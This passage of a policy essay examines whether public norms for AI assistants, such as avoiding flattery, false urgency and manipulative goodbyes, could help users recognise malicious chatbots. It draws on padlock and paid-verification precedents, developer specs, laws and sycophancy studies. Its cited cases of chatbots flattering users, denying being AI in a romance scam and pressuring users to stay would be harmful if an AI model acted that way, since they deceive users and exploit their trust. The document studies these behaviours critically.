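The same research found only 11 phishing sites with a certificate that requires proof of the owner's identity, and all 11 were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. This suggests that identity checks are harder to fake, but criminals may also have skipped the stricter certificate because a free one produced the same reassuring padlock.

The padlock still reassured people after it had lost its value. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users and found that 89% misunderstood what the icon meant. When shown a picture of an unfamiliar online shop, 74% said they would probably go on with an order if the padlock was there, compared with 50% if it was missing. Because the survey asked them to judge the shop's security, they may have paid more attention to the icon than they would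 while shopping.

In 2023, Google replaced Chrome's padlock icon with a neutral settings icon. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, reports that Chrome was by then loading more than 99% of pages over encrypted connections. Nearly every legitimate site had adopted encryption, but this did not distinguish them from phishing sites because criminals could adopt it just as easily.

Chrome still warns people about sites that don't encrypt. Like Singapore's "Likely-SCAM" label, that warning appears when a site or sender breaks the norm. An AI norm might also work better as a warning than as a badge. A badge for assistants that avoid urgency could mislead people as the padlock did, whereas a warning about urgent demands would not imply that every calm chatbot is trustworthy.

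### Paid verification on X

Twitter, now X, originally gave a blue check mark to prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed. The mark was hard to fake because an impersonator would have had to convince the company that they were someone else. In late 2022 the company began giving it to anyone who paid for a subscription.

A fee is a poor separating signal because everyone pays the same amount, so c_L and c_M are equal. It may even favour fraudsters, because someone promoting a fake investment could recover the fee from one victim, while a user who posts about gardening gains little from looking important.

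After the meaning of the blue check changed, more than half of American respondents in a survey for *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) thought that it still required proof of identity. The researchers also compared 2.85 million accounts just before the change and about two months later, and found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies were among those that more commonly gained the check. Promoting cryptocurrency isn't fraud, so the study doesn't show that swindlers bought the check in large numbers.

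The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for this and two other breaches of EU law, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but the Commission concluded that it forbids them to claim falsely that they have. It found that the deception "exposes users to scams, including impersonation frauds" (quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May).

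X has since changed the label on these accounts from "verified" to "premium" (Lecourrier.vn, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). It has also appealed the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the appeal.

X's verification checkmark was hard to copy until X began selling it. Anyone who certifies well-behaved AI assistants for a fee would also be tempted to sell the mark to assistants that don't meet the standard.

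### Why nearly every company has to take part

The earlier example of urgent messages shows how much depends on the last few companies to stop sending them. One contact in 100 is malicious, and 60% of malicious contacts are urgent, compared with 30% of legitimate ones. Suppose some companies stop sending urgent messages, while the other companies and the fraudsters carry on as before.

| Share of legitimate contacts from companies that follow the norm | Legitimate contacts that are urgent | Chance that an urgent contact is malicious |
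|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2% |
| 50% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 3% | 17% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 67% |

When half the market stops sending urgent messages, such a message is still almost no evidence that a system is malicious. Most of the benefit comes as adoption rises from 90% to 99%, so a few large companies that refuse to take part can prevent most of it for all users.

Each company also has a reason to refuse. Suppose there are 100 similar companies, and each earns $1 million a year from urgency while causing $3 million of extra fraud, spread evenly across all their users. If all 100 stopped, they would give up $100 million and prevent $300 million of fraud. But a single company that stopped would lose $1 million, and only $30,000 of the fraud it prevented would have hit its own users. The temptation can grow over time. Salvi and colleagues point out that major AI companies are experimenting with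 sponsored content in chats, although the industry had previously called such advertising a "last resort".

The incentives change once nearly everyone complies. At 99% adoption, an urgent message is more likely than not to come from a criminal, so sensible users would avoid any company that sent one, and the norm could sustain itself. That level is hard to reach because at 50% adoption a pushy company attracts hardly any suspicion. Singapore's banks avoided this problem by changing together within two weeks, under a regulator that could require it.

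A single bank can gain by acting alone, as NAB did, because its rule covers every message sent in its name. A customer who receives a text from "NAB" only needs to know NAB's policy. But no company's policy applies to a malicious chatbot that operates under its own name, so users could recognise it only by a norm they expected every assistant to follow.

Exceptions can weaken a norm even when everybody accepts it. The New Daily (2023) reports that NAB's rule covers only unexpected texts, and that individual staff may still send links to customers facing domestic violence or hardship, where another channel might be unsafe or impractical. According to the trade publication FST Media, the programme initially left out NAB subsidiaries such as Ubank. The exception for domestic violence is humane, but it means a text with a link could be real, and a fraudster can pretend to be a hardship officer.

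Singapore's government agencies also kept some links, for purposes such as getting people vaccinated during the pandemic. The home affairs ministry told parliament that agencies would use only addresses ending in ".gov.sg" and would not ask for passwords or other credentials on the linked sites (MHA 2022). This is a sensible compromise, but people now have to inspect the address instead of distrusting every link. An exception for genuine medical emergencies would create a similar difficulty for AI assistants, because a malicious health chatbot would claim to have found an emergency.

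### Verified identity and robotic voices

Verified identity has a clear advantage over norms of behaviour because pushy lawful companies don't weaken it. If a trustworthy body confirms who runs a chatbot, the confirmation is equally useful no matter how charming other assistants are. It can also work without users being vigilant. IMDA reports that in December 2022, phone companies in Singapore began blocking calls from abroad that used local numbers. International calls with the local prefix then fell from around 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023.

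But a system can be dishonest even when we know who runs it. A fraudster can register a company with a respectable name, run a chatbot through it for a few months and disappear. Checks strict enough to prevent this would also burden small, honest developers, which raises c_L. Criminals can also take over something that a legitimate owner has verified, as the 11 hacked websites show.

Identifying a system's operator may be most useful in combination with norms, because it lets others penalize the operator for breaking its promises. An anonymous operator can promise never to discourage outside advice and lose nothing by lying. If a regulator or a customer can find the operator and take it to court, a dishonest operator risks much more by making the same promise than an honest one does.

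The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan have proposed a simpler marker for speech: AI voices that sound deliberately robotic. Companies could do this cheaply with a ring modulator, an audio effect long used for robots in films and television. People would know at once that they were talking to a machine, even if they joined the call halfway through.

However, a robotic voice is no better than politeness as a test of honesty. A malicious system that poses as a lawful assistant can easily add the effect, and one that poses as a grandson in trouble will leave it out. Listeners would learn to expect lawful AI to sound artificial, but they could not tell whether a natural voice belonged to a person or to a criminal's AI that imitated one well. The marker would help mainly when something else revealed that a natural-sounding caller was a machine, because the listener would then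 know that its operator had broken a rule that lawful companies follow.

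## The norms companies and lawmakers have set for AI assistants

Some AI companies publish rules for how their assistants should treat users, and lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have added others. Most of these rules aim to protect an assistant's own users. They could also help people recognise someone else's malicious system, but only if users know the rules, can see when an assistant breaks them, and rarely see a lawful assistant break them.

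### What the main developers promise

The most detailed rules come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published the current constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024 and released the latest version on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI built the new version around five values: serving what people really intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency and showing care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's earlier explanations of the Spec are still a fair guide to it.

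Under *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's model should be tactful without being dishonest, and shouldn't flatter people or give vague answers to placate them. OpenAI's model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, though it can take a side when a user asks it to.

Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only because the conversations do them good, as they would return to a trusted friend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

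Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets companies that build products on Claude restrict what it does, but doesn't let them direct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency. OpenAI's values of honesty and human agency would presumably rule out an invented deadline too.

Claude may comfort someone who relies on it emotionally, while helping them find support elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that clarified how the model should handle relationships with teenagers.

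Other developers' rules are harder to compare. Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app mainly cover harmful content. In May 2025 xAI began posting online the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin notes. Some of Meta's standards became public only through a leak. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal document had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage.

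The published rules don't cover every product built on these models. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is a default that developers and users can override. A developer could therefore use OpenAI's model to build a companion that endlessly admires its users, apparently without breaking the Spec. OpenAI's promise never to use hidden instructions to make its model less objective applies only to its own products, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic says on its constitution's web page that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

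### What a user could observe

Users can see some breaches of these rules in the conversation. An assistant that tells someone their friends will never understand them is plainly not helping them find support elsewhere. Flattery is harder to judge because users may not know whether they deserve the praise. Only half of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed noticed that a chatbot's guess at a user's IQ was inflated.

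Users can't check whether a company follows rules about its aims. Someone who has chatted for an hour can't tell whether OpenAI trained the model to help them or to keep them chatting. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour. The word "non-beneficial" is also hard to apply, since an hour spent discussing a divorce may be time well spent.

Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, partly so they can tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Users need to know roughly this when an assistant becomes pushy, although few are likely to check the Spec.

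Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also says models should use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, though Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is still a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character.

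Judgement may well produce better answers than fixed rules. An assistant that uses it can urge someone with chest pain to call an ambulance without pressuring someone who is choosing a sofa. But outsiders can spot a broken rule more easily than a lapse of judgement. Anthropic favours clear rules where the lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". It doesn't apply this to benign products that provide cover for malicious ones, but the same reasoning fits, because a fraudster gains when nobody can say exactly what a lawful assistant would never do.

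### How often lawful assistants break their own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o more flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this as an example of the significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave.

OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation that users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI now tests its models with the scenarios described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) and reports broad improvement over time. But the tests use only a few examples for each rule, so they can't measure how often users encounter violations.

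Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

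These rates limit how strongly flattery can indicate that a chatbot is malicious. Suppose one conversation in 100 is with a malicious chatbot, and malicious chatbots flatter their users in every conversation. If lawful assistants did so in 9% of conversations, the likelihood ratio would be about 11, and a flattering conversation would have about a 10% chance of being malicious. If lawful assistants did so in 25%, the ratio would be 4 and the chance about 4%. Real ratios would be lower, since some malicious chatbots don't flatter.

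Claude flatters people fairly often when they discuss relationships, a subject close to the one romance scammers exploit, even though Anthropic has told it not to. Other models may do so more often. A study in *Science* led by Cheng (2026) found that when people ask for personal advice, AI models affirm their actions 49% more often than human respondents do.

### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A user can't check most of these conditions during a conversation.

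The Act's duty to disclose is much easier to observe. Its timetable required companies, from 2 August 2026, to design AI systems so that people talking to them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious.

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of the gap between the two provisions. The European Commission has been preparing it since a 2024 review of consumer law, which raised concerns about dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The act will not become law until the Commission has made a proposal and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have agreed on a text.

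In the US, New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

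An early version of the California bill would also have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that rule. The final law exempts chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover many of the assistants that sell or arrange things for people.

Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires businesses to disclose that they are using a chatbot when a consumer might mistake it for a person. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots allows them to advertise a product in conversation only if they clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it.

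China's rules for human-like AI services deal most directly with emotional dependence. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to addict users, control them psychologically or replace human contact. It also required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services had to offer an easy way to exit and stop when a user asked to leave. Slachmuijlder's *Designed to Agree* describes China's measures as a shift from regulating what AI says to regulating how it relates to people.

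The Chinese draft covers both whether an app is designed to be addictive and how it responds when a user tries to leave. Outsiders can't easily determine a company's design goals, but any user can type "goodbye" and see how the app responds. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, five companion apps responded manipulatively to 37% of goodbyes. If all lawful apps let users leave immediately, a chatbot that begged its user to stay would stand out.

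### Whether these rules make malicious systems stand out

A rule can expose malicious systems only if users can see when it is broken and malicious operators lose something by following it. Few of the rules meet both conditions.

| Rule | Can a user see a breach? | What would a malicious system lose by complying? |
|---|---|---|
| No flattery | Sometimes | Some of its appeal |
| No training for revenue or time spent | No | Nothing, since nobody outside can check |
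| No false urgency | The pressure, but often not the falsehood | A lot if it needs money today, little if it can wait |
| Help users find support elsewhere | Yes, over several conversations | Possibly the victim, if a friend recognises the scam |
| Disclose that it is an AI | Only if something else reveals the AI | Nothing if it already poses as an assistant, almost everything if it poses as a person |
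| Let users leave when they ask | Yes | Little if the victim will come back tomorrow |
| Label advertisements | No, if the label is missing | Some credibility |

The AI in the week-long romance experiment by Gressel and colleagues had instructions to deny being an AI, so disclosure laws would be a serious obstacle to it. But its targets wouldn't have noticed that a disclosure was missing, because human strangers don't send one either. A malicious health assistant, by contrast, can announce that it is an AI, remind people to take breaks and look more respectable as a result.

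The most promising norm in the table is to help users find support elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written versions of it, and it resembles the rule against discouraging outside advice, which is risky for a scam to follow. Neither company tells users to expect it from every assistant. If they did, users could more easily recognise a chatbot that steered them away from their family or pharmacist.

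Low adoption weakens even a well-chosen norm. In the earlier example, an urgent message had only a 4% chance of being malicious when half of legitimate contacts came from companies that had stopped using urgency. Anthropic and OpenAI run popular assistants, but much of the emotional pressure researchers have recorded comes from other companies' companion apps. A user who moves between ChatGPT and a companion app sees two standards of behaviour, and may reasonably conclude that AI products have no common standard.

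These rules can reduce fraud without helping anyone recognise it. If a fraudster builds a chatbot on Claude and instructs it to invent a deadline, it may refuse. That weakens the scam even if the victim has never heard of the constitution. But fraudsters can switch to a model they can download and alter, so this protection works mainly against less determined fraudsters.

### Why companies find flattery hard to give up

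People tend to like assistants that agree with them. In Cheng's experiments, people who talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers more highly than others did and were more willing to return to it for similar advice.

The best evidence on longer use comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,364 American adults for a three-week study. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. They chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

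People who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one, and felt better afterwards. They also felt more understood. This feeling grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations, while their mood after each conversation stayed level or declined slightly. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to lose its appeal quickly. The cover claim would also need evidence that people became less suspicious of flattery, which the experiment didn't measure.

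The benefits didn't extend beyond the chat. At the end, people who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from friends and family. But they didn't spend less time with other people.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation made people feel more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough, and expect to have to work harder to make someone close to them understand. Both effects were small. But if they carry over to decisions about money or health, flattery from lawful assistants could make people slightly less likely to consult a friend who would recognise a scam. This would help malicious systems even if users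 were just as able to recognise them as before.

In another experiment, the researchers tested the preferences of 500 people. Each participant had a short exchange with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

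Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles doesn't reduce the preference for sycophancy and is unlikely to be a sufficient remedy. The first claim goes a little beyond the experiment, which had no comparison group without a choice. But the experiment does show that most people will choose flattery after trying the alternatives. This casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, one of the remedies it announced after withdrawing its flattering update.

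Still, about 45% chose a version that didn't flatter them, so a franker assistant could attract many customers, though its maker would lose some of the rest to a competitor.

The size of the loss may depend on what a company measures. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) reports that users appear to engage more with agreeable models. Even so, some people might prefer an agreeable chatbot but write more to one that challenges them. In that case, a company that trains on people's ratings would drift towards flattery, while one that measures how much they write might not. But users who write more won't necessarily renew their subscriptions.

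A company may also drift without intending to, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up ratings in 2025. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, warns of a similar drift from tests that give two versions of a model to different groups of users. If a company keeps whichever version people return to more, it gradually selects for retention, even if nobody sets out to build a clingy assistant. A sincere promise about the company's intentions wouldn't prevent this. To keep the promise, the company would have to both measure why people return and reject some versions that do well in the tests.

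### Advertising in assistants

Advertising gives companies another reason to hold people's attention. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began in February with American users of its free and cheapest paid versions. It promised to label the ads, separate them from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placement. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads on its platforms, though not in every country.

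Even when advertisements are labeled, users can't see whether an answer is independent of advertisers. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, "Sponsored" labels and a warning did little to protect people from a chatbot that argued for the sponsored books. OpenAI's arrangement should be safer if the company keeps its promise, because the model wouldn't argue for the advertiser.

Keeping advertisements out of answers could also be a useful norm. If every lawful assistant followed it, any paid pitch in an answer would be a violation. But honest assistants recommend products too, so a user who reads a warm recommendation for a sleep medication couldn't tell whether anyone had paid for it.

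Companies' advertising policies differ, which makes it harder for users to know what to expect from an assistant. Claude has no advertisements, ChatGPT may put them beside an answer, and Meta may use a conversation to choose the advertisements it shows elsewhere. Remembering these policies would not help a user judge an unfamiliar assistant that operates under its own name.

### When warmth and pressure are useful

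Much of the behaviour that gives malicious systems cover is also valuable to users. A person who forgets their tablets may want an assistant that nags them, and someone who has just lost a parent probably doesn't want a neutral summary of perspectives on grief. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. People who used the sycophantic AI gave clearly higher ratings for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, while the two groups gave about equal ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. A company that removed all affirmation would therefore take away something people value, at least in the short term.

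Warmth and sycophancy can be separated to some extent. In these experiments, all versions of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone and style, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. An assistant can be kind to a grieving person without saying they were right to stop speaking to their brother. But the two may be hard to separate in practice, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic.

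Some useful persuasion requires an assistant to resist what the user wants. The October version of OpenAI's Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives the example of a user about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret it, but should leave the decision to them. A strict rule against pressing people could discourage even this. Slachmuijlder cites a study by Hruschka and Appel in which chatbots reduced political polarisation when they challenged people constructively instead of simply affirming them.

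The legally required reminders are a form of benign pressure. A teenager who has talked to an AI companion for three hours may need the interruption. But people tend to stop noticing an identical notice that appears every three hours, as the students in the app-store experiment did with their security warnings. Reminders that are too frequent could also make people pay less attention to more important ones.

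A norm that makes lawful products worse harms every user, whereas cover harms only people who meet a malicious system. Suppose a ban on repeated reminders made an assistant worth $2 a year less to each of its 10 million users, a total loss of $20 million a year. If the average victim of a fraudulent chatbot lost $1,000, the ban would have to prevent 20,000 frauds a year, or one for every 500 users, to break even financially. No experiment has measured how much cover lawful products provide, so nobody can say whether a ban would prevent anywhere near that many.

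This calculation favours narrow rules over general restraint. A ban on invented deadlines barely affects an honest company, while a ban on mentioning any deadline could make someone miss an appointment. Similarly, an assistant can remind a patient about their tablets three times a day without discouraging them from ringing a pharmacist.
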